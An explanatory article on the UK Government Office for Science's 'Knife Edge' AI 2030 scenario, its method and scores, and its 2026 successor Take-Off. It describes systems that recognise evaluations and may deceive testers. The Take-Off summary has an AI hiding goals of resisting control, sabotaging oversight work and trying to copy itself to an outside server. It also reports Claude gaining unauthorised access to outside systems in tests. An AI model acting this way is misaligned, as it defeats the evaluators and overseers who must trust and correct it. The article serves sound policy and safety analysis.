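# "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge": the UK Government Office for Science's 2030 scenario

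## What the scenario describes and why it was written

"Advanced AI on a knife edge" is one of five scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030 that the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote in 2023. In it, a large technology company launches a system that seems able to do almost any cognitive task. The company presents it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The system brings large benefits and passes its safety checks, but nobody can be sure it is safe.

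GO-Science advises ministers on science and on long-term questions. Its head, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, according to the National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (2017). The AI scenarios are one of the office's Foresight projects, which study how a subject might develop over the coming years or decades.

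The Government Office for Science wrote its 2030 scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The UK government brought other governments, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, to discuss the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year. In March 2023, a large group of AI researchers and entrepreneurs had called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

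Officials preparing for the summit could not get a settled forecast from experts. When GO-Science asked when a first AGI might arrive, the dates ranged from 2025 to 2070, according to its *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). Several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts did not consider it possible at all.

### What a policy scenario is

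Scenarios help officials plan despite that kind of disagreement. Each is a coherent story about a plausible future that officials can use to test their ideas. For example, a department that wants to require safety tests before an AI model goes on sale can ask how well the rule would work if a model passed every test and still worried the testers. GO-Science calls this stress-testing. It also recommends testing plans against sudden shocks and "backcasting", in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there.

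GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the fuller account of the five futures, stresses that they are not predictions and that the real future will probably mix elements of them all. It attaches no probabilities to them.

GO-Science also wrote the scenarios "policy-off", meaning they assume the UK government introduces no new policy to shape AI. This lets officials use them to see what their own response would change. GO-Science acknowledged that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Companies and governments still act in the stories, and in the Knife Edge scenario they make some progress together on safety measures.

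GO-Science also deliberately left out a benign scenario. Most of the experts it consulted thought policy intervention would be needed to reduce the risks and secure the benefits, so scenarios without intervention were unlikely to turn out well. GO-Science put the hopeful material, on productivity, public services and science, into a separate sketch of a positive future. The gloom of the five scenarios is therefore not a finding about where AI is heading.

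### Three publications

The scenarios came out in stages. The short version appeared on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, in Annex A to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Each scenario there is a few hundred words long, and GO-Science promised a more detailed report "shortly".

That fuller report is dated January 2024, but the government published it only on 28 April 2025, when DSIT added it to the same web page as Annex C. The scenario places its turning points in 2025, and almost a third of that year had already passed. GO-Science published the replacement set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), on 15 June 2026, and the successor to this scenario is called Take-Off. *AI Scenarios 2030* gives April 2025 as the publication date of the 2023 scenarios, which is true only of the fuller report.

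All three publications state that they are not government policy. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote in the foreword to the 2026 set that officials across government had nonetheless used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and GO-Science said the scenarios were in regular demand. It did not name any policy that changed as a result. The only worked example it published, from the Department of Health and Social Care, uses the 2026 set, so the evidence that the original scenarios were widely used comes mainly from GO-Science's own statements.

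### The story, from 2025 to 2030

The fuller report describes four developments in 2025 that lead to the 2030 scenario. Researchers make a major breakthrough in the architecture of AI models, which calms fears that "scaling laws" (the observed pattern of models improving as developers add computing power and data) are reaching their limit. Competition between the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, speeds up development. A highly capable AI system drives a major medical breakthrough, and public opinion shifts in favour of more advanced AI. Companies that use AI to support their workers perform better than those that make people redundant, though it is unclear how long this will last.

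AI capability then rises quickly, and as 2030 approaches a big technology company claims to have built an AGI. Some people are sceptical, but the evidence seems to support the claim. GO-Science never quite says that the system is an AGI, and writes of a service "badged as AGI" and an "AGI-like system". It is similarly cautious in the rest of the 2023 annex, where it warned that many of the experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, and that people would probably dispute whether any given system qualified. It also said that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, whatever it is called.

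The system has long-term memory and can reason. It can work on the same task for days or weeks, planning the steps and setting its own sub-goals with little or no human oversight, and it can complete almost any task without specific training. It handles several kinds of data and has a very accurate model of the real world. Engineers have already connected it to robots, with carefully designed guardrails, so that it can do physical work. There are also signs that it might be able to improve itself rapidly, although safety mechanisms have so far kept this under control.

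A single company owns the system, which took vast amounts of computing power and data to build. Investors are spending heavily on attempts to match it, but only the other frontier labs look close, with start-ups and open-source developers far behind. The company sells access to individuals and businesses at a price most can afford, but keeps secret the architecture and the weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy). Hackers are trying to get in, and spending on cyber security is high.

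In the scenario, the labs developed safeguards alongside their models throughout the 2020s, and the new system passes the agreed checks. But those checks may no longer be good enough. Evaluators cannot test such a general system in every way people might use it. They have little confidence that they could detect deception, and they do not know whether good results reflect how the system will normally behave or whether it is conforming because it recognises a test, an ability researchers now call evaluation awareness.

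Another worry is that the system might evade its guardrails, run its own training or rewrite its own code. Some researchers in the scenario think this could set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence, with catastrophic results if it had access to critical systems. Even if the developers keep control of the system, criminals or hostile states might be able to do serious harm if they got hold of it.

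Daily life in the scenario is fairly good for now. Most people are happy to use AI as a personal assistant, and many feel positive about it because it is helping to solve big health problems. Businesses have adopted it widely and become more productive. AI has notably disrupted labour markets, but net job losses are limited, and some employers have used the productivity gains to shorten the working week. Adoption is slightly lower among less skilled people, small and medium-sized businesses and the public sector. The UK is competitive in advanced AI but does not lead the world, while the countries that host the frontier labs have gained a strategic economic advantage. The new system could upset this arrangement because it is likely to disrupt work much more than anything before it.

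In the scenario, governments and leading companies have said throughout the decade that they want to develop safe AI together, and they have made some progress on safety measures. But they cannot agree on how to make the new generation of systems safe, particularly now that AI is so embedded in society. Some people also see the power of the big technology companies as an obstacle to effective global regulation.

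### What the knife edge is

The title refers to two possible futures that people in the scenario cannot tell apart. In the fuller report, GO-Science asked whether the system poses a genuine catastrophic risk or promises "revolutionary opportunities for society". The opportunities it imagined include faster progress on fusion energy and carbon capture and a vast range of other advances, while the risk is the loss of control that some of the researchers fear.

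The safety checks cannot establish that the system is safe, because a dangerous system might also pass them if it recognised them as checks. GO-Science judged that, of the five scenarios, this one has both the largest potential benefits and the most potential to end in catastrophe, which makes it the hardest in which to weigh risk against reward. Even the good outcome would bring winners and losers, and changes that many people would find unsettling.

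Some of the experts GO-Science spoke to thought such outcomes were implausible by 2030, while others thought them plausible enough to plan for. Members of the public were also divided. When the research company Thinks presented the five scenarios to 32 people in three places, participants saw significant opportunities in this one but struggled to picture them, and they talked perhaps more openly about fear of the unknown than they did about the others. The group was small and the scenarios deliberately emphasise risks, so the reaction is weak evidence of what the wider public would think.

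### How the two versions differ

The short version and the fuller report have the same plot, but GO-Science changed several details that matter to anyone quoting the scenario.

| Point | GO-Science, October 2023 | GO-Science, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning points in 2025 | None | Four |
| Self-improvement | "Cautious testing" suggests that the system may be capable of it | "Convincing evidence" that the system might be capable of rapid self-improvement |
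| Length of tasks | Complex tasks with several planning steps; no duration | Several days or weeks on the same task |
| Range of tasks | Almost any cognitive task | Almost any task |
| Behaviour under test | The system may be concealing things | The system may be conforming to expectations |
| Work | Disruption, with some employers supporting workers instead of replacing them | Notable disruption, but "reasonably well managed" |
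| Relations between states in 2030 | A new "dash for AI" by countries and companies | Slow progress on cooperation |

The revisions make the system more powerful and the world around it slightly calmer. The most striking change is on self-improvement, but it is smaller than it first looks. "Convincing evidence" that a system *might* improve itself rapidly is still only evidence of a possibility, and in neither version has the system begun to improve itself uncontrollably.

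### The questions for government

The short version closes with four policy issues: how to regulate the many uses of so general a system, how to prevent existential risks if society comes to depend on it, how governments should respond to the power of private companies, and how to get through a period of rapid change. In the fuller report GO-Science posed five questions:

- How can anyone evaluate the broad range of things that such a system can do?
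- How should governments respond when private companies hold so much power?
- How far can evaluators trust their results if the system becomes aware of the evaluation?
- Once people depend on the system, how can anyone pause its use to resolve a safety concern?
- How can concern about catastrophe lead to global action to control advanced AI?

GO-Science left these open but drew some lessons for near-term policy. Evaluators will need either to find a method that does not rely on testing every possible use or to keep evaluating a model long after its release. Policymakers should make sure that developers design ways to recall and contain a model well in advance, because a release becomes harder to slow down, patch or reverse as the economy comes to rely on it. They will also have to decide how to regulate the businesses that control such systems and how to keep the systems from people who would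 misuse them. GO-Science said that more international cooperation would help in all five scenarios, although the technology companies' market power could make it harder to achieve in this one. It added that people who rely on a very capable system may lose skills that they would need again if someone had to shut it off.

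## How the five scenarios were built and what sets this one apart

The Knife Edge scenario began as one of 32 possible combinations of assumptions about AI in 2030. GO-Science developed it using expert workshops and "general morphological analysis", a technique in which analysts list the possible values of several factors and rule out the combinations that do not make sense. More than 70 people from universities, companies and government departments contributed to the workshops and reviews. The outside advisers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, one of the frontier labs whose future the scenarios describe.

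### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The scenarios are built from "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. Desk research and workshops produced a first list of 27 narrower uncertainties, although the published table has 28. They included whether AI will improve itself, the supply of computing power, public sentiment and the level of global conflict. GO-Science grouped them under five headings: capability, access (in full, "ownership, access, and constraints"), safety, use and geopolitics.

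All five scenarios share some developments that seemed too likely to count as uncertain. In each, frontier models keep improving for the next few years, a few companies stay at or near the frontier, AI worsens existing harms such as disinformation, and more online services build in AI.

For each critical uncertainty, the team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which became the two ends of an axis.

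| Axis | Low end (1) | High end (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually. Systems respond to requests under human oversight and do not improve themselves. | An initial AGI acts without human input, including in the physical world. It sets its own goals and improves itself. |
| Access | Controlled: big technology companies own most systems and run them centrally. Models need heavy investment, and data and chips are scarce. | Open: start-ups and open-source developers play a larger part, and more people run models locally. Models need less money and computing power. |
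| Safety | AI develops faster than safety measures. Developers release systems before fully evaluating them, and critical services rely on AI because it is useful. | Safety measures are reliable and keep pace. People can interpret the models, which follow widely accepted values, and critical services use AI only where there is confidence in the safeguards. |
| Use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life. Businesses offer few attractive products and are not open about using AI, and public sentiment is negative. | AI is part of many daily activities. Businesses offer attractive products and disclose their use of AI, and public sentiment is positive. |
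| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions. There is more conflict and more disruption to supply chains. | Countries share resources and align their rules. There is less conflict and less disruption. |

GO-Science acknowledged that allowing only two outcomes per axis was an unrealistic simplification, but it limited the five axes to 32 combinations. Analysts compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes and ruled out pairs that were particularly implausible or incoherent. Excluding one pair removes the eight combinations that contain it. The full comparison left 13 candidates, and the experts voted to choose five.

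The vote was meant to produce a diverse and interesting set, so a scenario's inclusion among the five is not evidence that it is likely. Readers also cannot tell how much support the Knife Edge scenario had, because GO-Science did not publish the vote counts or the 19 rejected combinations in its account of the method.

Finally, officials wrote the stories and put back some of the detail that the two-outcome axes had removed. They left out the most radical possibilities and listed them separately as ten "wildcards", which they considered possible but not likely by 2030. Policy teams can use these as sudden shocks when they test a plan. People in the Knife Edge scenario fear two of the wildcards, though neither has happened by the time the scenario ends: an AI that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence, and a security breach that gives anyone access to a leading company's models.

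### The other four scenarios

GO-Science scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis.

| Axis | Knife Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Use | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

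The access score measures how widely control over AI systems is spread, and has little to do with how many people can use them. The Knife Edge scenario scores 1 because a single company controls the leading system, even though most people can afford to use it.

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers link several narrower systems together in the late 2020s and produce highly capable autonomous agents. Scientists use them to develop vaccines and new energy-storage materials, but there are also serious accidents and cyber-attacks, and intelligence services learn that terrorist groups are using the tools to develop biological weapons. The Knife Edge system is just as capable, but its owner could in principle withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can recall it once copies have spread.

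In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", capable but fairly narrow systems, including robots and self-driving vehicles, replace large numbers of workers. Unemployment and poverty rise, and people protest and strike. This harm occurs even though most operators find that the systems behave as expected. In the Knife Edge scenario, job losses are limited, and the worry is that the system might not be doing what it seems to be doing.

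In the AI "Wild West", many companies and states run moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian countries. Criminals use AI for fraud, identity theft and voice cloning on a scale the authorities struggle to handle. The problem in that scenario is how many systems there are and how many people misuse them, whereas the problem in the Knife Edge scenario is one system that nobody can fully evaluate.

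AI Disappoints describes a slowdown. Systems still make too many mistakes for work where accuracy matters, investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing, and most people are indifferent to AI. Capability improves so slowly that safety researchers have time to catch up, unlike the evaluators in the Knife Edge scenario.

Adding up the differences in scores gives a rough measure of how far each scenario is from the Knife Edge scenario. GO-Science did not publish such a measure, so these totals are this reference's own calculation. AI Disrupts the Workforce is the closest, with a total of 5. It has the same score on access and differs by 1 point on capability, 1 on safety, 2 on use and 1 on cooperation. The total is 8 for AI Disappoints, 10 for the AI "Wild West" and 11 for Unpredictable Advanced AI.

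These totals are only a guide. The scale only ranks the scenarios, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The result also depends heavily on the access axis. Without it, Unpredictable Advanced AI falls from 11 to 7 and is closer to the Knife Edge scenario than AI Disappoints is.

The scores are also fairly loose. The Knife Edge scenario has a 5 for use and AI Disrupts the Workforce has a 3, yet in the detailed assumptions accompanying the stories, start-ups and other small firms adopt frontier AI more widely in AI Disrupts the Workforce than in Knife Edge. GO-Science derived those assumptions from the stories rather than from any quantitative study.

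### What members of the public thought

GO-Science ran its public workshops with Thinks and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was a government body at the time. Each of the 32 participants attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online. They discussed how much weight the UK should give to safety, capability, use and constraints such as regulation, then read about the five futures and discussed the question again.

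Participants agreed that safety was the top priority. They wanted AI to be capable enough to be useful, but they were more comfortable giving up some capability than some safety, and they saw constraints largely as a way to achieve safety. They also wanted safety measures to come before advances in capability, which is stricter than the Knife Edge scenario, where the labs develop the two side by side.

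For this scenario, participants thought the risks outweighed benefits such as advanced assistants and safer driverless cars. They worried that people would lose their autonomy and become inferior to AI, and they also raised cyber-attacks, fraud, privacy and job losses. Some were concerned that the minority without access would fall behind, which would increase inequality and crime. One participant feared that the system would outsmart people and get past security, and said this was "not a risk worth taking".

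Participants had mixed views on whether the scenario was plausible, though some found it quite likely given how fast AI seemed to be moving. They thought this future would need constraints on AI. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, which did not frighten them.

The wording may have influenced how workshop participants reacted. The main summary of the Knife Edge scenario describes a system that may be impossible to evaluate across all its applications. The summary in the workshop chapter describes one that may be "so capable that it can bypass safety systems", which is more alarming and more definite. If participants read something like the second version, they were responding more to the idea that the system might already be beyond control than to the difficulty of evaluating it.

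### Why a system that might be dangerous scored 4 for safety

The Knife Edge scenario's safety score of 4 is the most surprising score in the set, because the scenario also has very high capability and little cooperation. Experts at the workshops thought that high capability went most naturally with controlled access, low cooperation and *less* safe systems, because safety measures and regulation tend to lag behind. They also thought that safer systems were more likely in a world with more cooperation.

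The combination is still possible. Analysts removed only the pairs that seemed particularly implausible, and several other parts of the scenario fit the experts' views well. For example, the experts expected large companies to be good at getting people to adopt a technology, and people to use systems more if they considered them safe.

The 4 is partly justified, since the labs have built safeguards throughout the decade and the system has passed the agreed checks. But the top of the safety axis requires safeguards that keep pace with AI and models that people can interpret, and by the end of the scenario evaluators are not sure they can rely on their own results. The score fits the years before the system's launch much better than the period after it, and is probably best read as a measure of how safe the system appears to be.

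### The 2026 revision: Take-Off

GO-Science changed the score from 4 to 1 in the set it published in June 2026. It had rewritten all the scenarios, this time with DSIT and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The method stayed the same, but some of the axes changed. Job losses, previously part of use, became a sixth critical uncertainty called "labour displacement". Safety became "security", access became "distribution and model access", and use became "adoption".

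GO-Science also grouped the new scenarios by the pace of AI progress up to 2030. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply only in Take-Off, the official successor to the Knife Edge scenario.

| Axis | Knife Edge (2023) | Take-Off (2026) | Transformation Economy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 3 |
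| Access | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour displacement | No separate score | 5 | 4 |

Take-Off also absorbed themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI. GO-Science said the two older scenarios overlapped and both dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Merging them made room for Augmented Growth, a more hopeful scenario in which AI mostly supports workers and becomes much safer. GO-Science lowered Take-Off's safety score to reflect its main themes more accurately and to include those of Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had scored 1. Take-Off's cooperation score fell from 2 to 1 because a race between countries is now central.

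Take-Off merges the Knife Edge scenario with Unpredictable Advanced AI. The two overlap in subject and level of capability, although they are the furthest apart by score. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pirate software and seize computing power to finish their tasks, so they are clearly misaligned. In the Knife Edge scenario, misalignment is only suspected. Take-Off leaves out the open-source breakthrough, but keeps the low safety score and makes the misalignment certain. On the five shared axes, it is 5 points from Unpredictable Advanced AI, which it absorbed, and 6 from the Knife Edge scenario, which it officially replaced, so by this rough measure it is slightly closer to Unpredictable Advanced AI.

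Take-Off is much darker. From 2029, the leading systems outperform human experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and AI that does AI research sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement. A partnership between the US government and the country's leading AI companies controls the most advanced systems. China is close behind, and each side neglects safety for fear of losing the race. The economy grows rapidly, but unemployment rises above recession levels.

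The leading system acquired goals of resisting human control and gaining influence during training, without its operators knowing. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but such incidents look isolated and the fixes appear to work. Nobody can verify the system's internal reasoning. By 2030 it has significant control over critical systems.

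The people in Take-Off are therefore about as badly informed as those in the Knife Edge scenario, but the reader knows more. In 2023, GO-Science left open whether the system was dangerous, so officials using the scenario had to make decisions without knowing. GO-Science tells readers of Take-Off that the system has concealed goals.

This makes Take-Off a good test of whether a policy would catch or contain a deceptive system. It also prevents officials from assuming that the reassuring interpretation is correct. But it is a weaker test of how to act when the evidence could point either way. If a department wanted the power to suspend an AI system on suspicion alone, any suspension that worked would be worthwhile in Take-Off. In the Knife Edge scenario, suspension might prevent a catastrophe, or it might needlessly take a safe and very useful system away from hospitals and businesses, so a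 government would have to weigh both possible mistakes.

GO-Science kept part of the original problem in the 2026 set as an example of a shock, which officials can add to any of the new scenarios. In this shock, agreed checks fail because nobody can evaluate "general intelligence" across all applications.

### The closer match: Transformation Economy

Based on scores alone, Transformation Economy is the 2026 scenario most like the Knife Edge scenario. It differs from Knife Edge by 3 points across the five shared axes, while Take-Off differs by 6. GO-Science lists Transformation Economy as the successor to AI Disrupts the Workforce, but those two scenarios differ by 4 points.

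Transformation Economy partly resembles the Knife Edge scenario. Two US companies dominate the market, most businesses use AI, and the systems generally act as intended. Public services improve and scientific research speeds up. But AI pushes unemployment to the level of a recession, and only half of the people it replaces find new jobs, whereas the Knife Edge scenario has limited net job losses and a widely contented public. Developers in Transformation Economy can also verify some of their models' reasoning, so there is much less doubt about whether a system is deceiving its testers. That doubt could return later. In the outlook to 2040, GO-Science warns that fully automated AI research could suddenly produce systems whose reasoning people struggle to understand.

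Comparing the two sets requires care because GO-Science redefined the scales. The 2026 scores are relative to the AI of 2026, and even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those available then. The security axis now explicitly covers the severity of malicious use, and limits on data and computing power now count under capability rather than access.

The effect is clearest for capability. The system in the Knife Edge scenario scored 5 in 2023 and can work on one task for several days or weeks. The systems in Transformation Economy score only 3, yet they complete tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. These durations are not strictly comparable, because the first is the AI's working time and the second is a person's. Still, the Knife Edge system would probably not earn a clear 5 on the new scale, and the gap between the two scenarios may be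 smaller than two points.

Neither replacement is enough on its own for anyone who has used the Knife Edge scenario to test a policy. Transformation Economy keeps much of the scenario's economy, with dominant private companies and widespread use of AI in business, while Take-Off keeps the danger. The Department of Health and Social Care used both, together with Augmented Growth, when it adapted the 2026 set to health and care. But anyone testing a policy for a system that might be either safe or catastrophic still needs the 2023 version, because it is the only one in which GO-Science left open whether the system is safe.

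## A near-general system that passes its tests but cannot be shown to be safe

The Knife Edge scenario assumes that a company could build a system by 2030 that does almost any cognitive task, and that evaluators could test it at length and still not know whether it was safe. Experts disagreed about both assumptions in 2023, and developers and evaluators have since produced a good deal of evidence on each.

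### What experts expected in 2023

The experts GO-Science consulted disagreed about whether and when AGI might arrive. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the UK government's October 2023 paper that contains the short version of the scenario, reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Forecasts on some prediction platforms were for AGI much sooner. The surveys are hard to compare because they used different questions and definitions.

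The experts also disagreed about how AI would advance. Some thought developers could keep making breakthroughs by adding computing power and data to existing designs. Others thought this approach would reach a limit and further progress would need new architectures, better algorithms and better hardware. GO-Science drew on both views in the scenario, where computing power keeps growing and a breakthrough in architecture arrives in 2025.

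GO-Science does not make clear whether the experts who found "such outcomes" implausible by 2030 doubted that anyone would build the system or only that it would end in catastrophe. Someone could reasonably expect the system to be built and still think a catastrophe implausible.

### The claim to have built AGI

In the scenario, a company calls its service AGI as 2030 approaches. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Within a week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived.

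Neither of them specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI does define AGI, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), a summary of press coverage, says the company claimed that Astra had crossed this threshold, a stronger claim than Brockman made to reporters. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible $850 billion stock flotation, the kind of commercial interest that GO-Science had warned about in 2023.

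Many outside researchers were unconvinced. Some thought Astra's record scores came more from heavy prompt optimisation than from general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The term "AGI" has also become less precise, a problem Musser discussed the same autumn in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows why the argument is hard to settle. A model explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the software that the organisers, ARC Prize, use for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. ARC Prize cautioned that even a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI.

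GO-Science expected this kind of dispute. But in the scenario the evidence seems to support the company's claim despite the scepticism, while the evidence for Astra is more mixed.

### How the system's abilities compare with those of late 2026

GO-Science gave its imaginary system abilities that closely follow a list in its October 2023 paper of what frontier models still needed. The list included better memory, planning and accuracy, more autonomy, a better understanding of the physical world and some ability to self-improve after release. Most definitions of AGI would require all of these.

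#### Long tasks and autonomy

The scenario's system can work on one task for days or weeks, whereas AutoGPT, the best-known autonomous agent in 2023, often got stuck in a loop of its own questions and answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a related measure, which is the length of the software tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a person would need. In its 2026 set, GO-Science cited METR figures showing that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

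METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working month in about seven months, after two more doublings.

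This is close to what GO-Science imagined, although METR measures how long a task takes a person, while the scenario refers to how long the AI takes. A system that succeeds half the time is also far from one that can complete almost any task. METR's results are strongest where a computer can check the answer. Faisal reported that no model met the required standard on work that calls for judgement.

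Current models already do much of their work without step-by-step supervision. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. This is fairly good evidence that models can set their own sub-goals, though a company's demonstration is a poor guide to how often they fail.

#### Memory and generality

Memory is a weaker match. Astra scores much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, which suggests that it still depends on surrounding software to carry its reasoning forward. GO-Science's 2026 capability scale also suggests a gap, since even the improved systems at its lowest level cannot learn continuously after release.

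Generality is harder to judge, because models have become very strong in some fields but not equally strong in others. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI said an internal model had generated the proposed proof, which Astra was then used to formalise and verify. The AGI Society said the proof was still open to independent scrutiny and noted that the internal model was more capable than Astra, so the result cannot count towards the claim about Astra. The case also shows that a company's best system may be unavailable to the public, whereas in the scenario the most capable system is on sale.

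The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. When Astra came out, it led the index. Its record was in mathematics, but it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a new overall record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

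A high score on the index does not mean a model can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is one employer's test, but it is closer to the scenario's "almost any task" than a mathematics benchmark is.

#### Robots and self-improvement

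General-purpose models can control robots too, with moderate success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In the scenario, the system already does physical work for its owner.

Of the system's abilities, self-improvement contributes most to the danger in the scenario. In 2023, GO-Science described using AI feedback in training as a possible first step towards self-improvement. Astra is the first OpenAI model to be trained with significant supervision from other models.

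AI is also speeding up the work of human researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it did not measure how much faster either group was than researchers without AI.

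In both examples, people still decide what to train and when. The scenario's researchers fear a system that evades its guardrails and trains itself, and neither example is evidence of that.

### Was there an architectural breakthrough?

GO-Science's scenario has a major breakthrough in AI model architecture in 2025. The obvious candidate is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, and by June 2026 GO-Science counted this kind of reasoning among the main changes since its original scenarios.

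Reasoning models are probably not an architectural breakthrough in the strict sense. GO-Science's example of one was the transformer, the 2017 neural network design that underlies modern language models. Developers built reasoning models mainly by changing how they train a model and how much computing it does before answering. But reasoning models had much the same effect as the breakthrough in the scenario, because they gave labs another way to turn computing power into ability.

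The older method of scaling has also continued. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips for Astra, its largest training run so far. This supports the experts who thought existing designs could still advance considerably, and suggests the scenario requires a smaller technical surprise than GO-Science assumed.

GO-Science's June 2026 scenarios still cover a wide range of possible AI capability in 2030. At the lowest level, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At the middle level, it matches most people at most of them, and at the highest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Only the highest level clearly includes a system like the one in the Knife Edge scenario.

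### Too many uses to test

Evaluators test a model's safety on a sample of tasks that should represent how people will use it. The more general the model, the harder such a sample is to find, and people may use the model in ways its developers never expected. In 2023 there were no universally agreed measures of a model's most dangerous characteristics, and experts did not know what a suitable measure would be for some of them. Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of their 2026 update that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

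One reply is that engineers rarely test any product in every situation. They test it in the most demanding situations and rely on their understanding of how it works. GO-Science likewise suggested either a method that does not test every use or longer testing after release.

Anthropic has tried to make a case for safety that does not depend on testing every use. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. Besides alignment tests, Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and an examination of how it had trained the current models.

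Continued checking can find problems that earlier checks missed, but sometimes only after the event. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The wider search is reassuring, but taking seven months to find a case would be much more serious if the system could do irreversible damage.

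### Systems that recognise a test

Even a representative test could mislead if the system recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In 2023 GO-Science listed the ability to tell testing from real use among those that future models might acquire. Anthropic has since named this as a limitation of its own risk report, acknowledging that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing about evaluations than its predecessor did.

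However, a model that notices a task looks artificial might still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Evaluators therefore need to know whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, and one way to find out is to read the reasoning it writes down. That method is becoming harder to rely on. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, although the model still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

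In Anthropic's four cases, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. GO-Science worried about a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. These cases suggest that a system could also do harm because it mistakes a real situation for a test, so even a model that never tries to deceive anyone would need to judge correctly which situation it was in.

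### What a pass is worth

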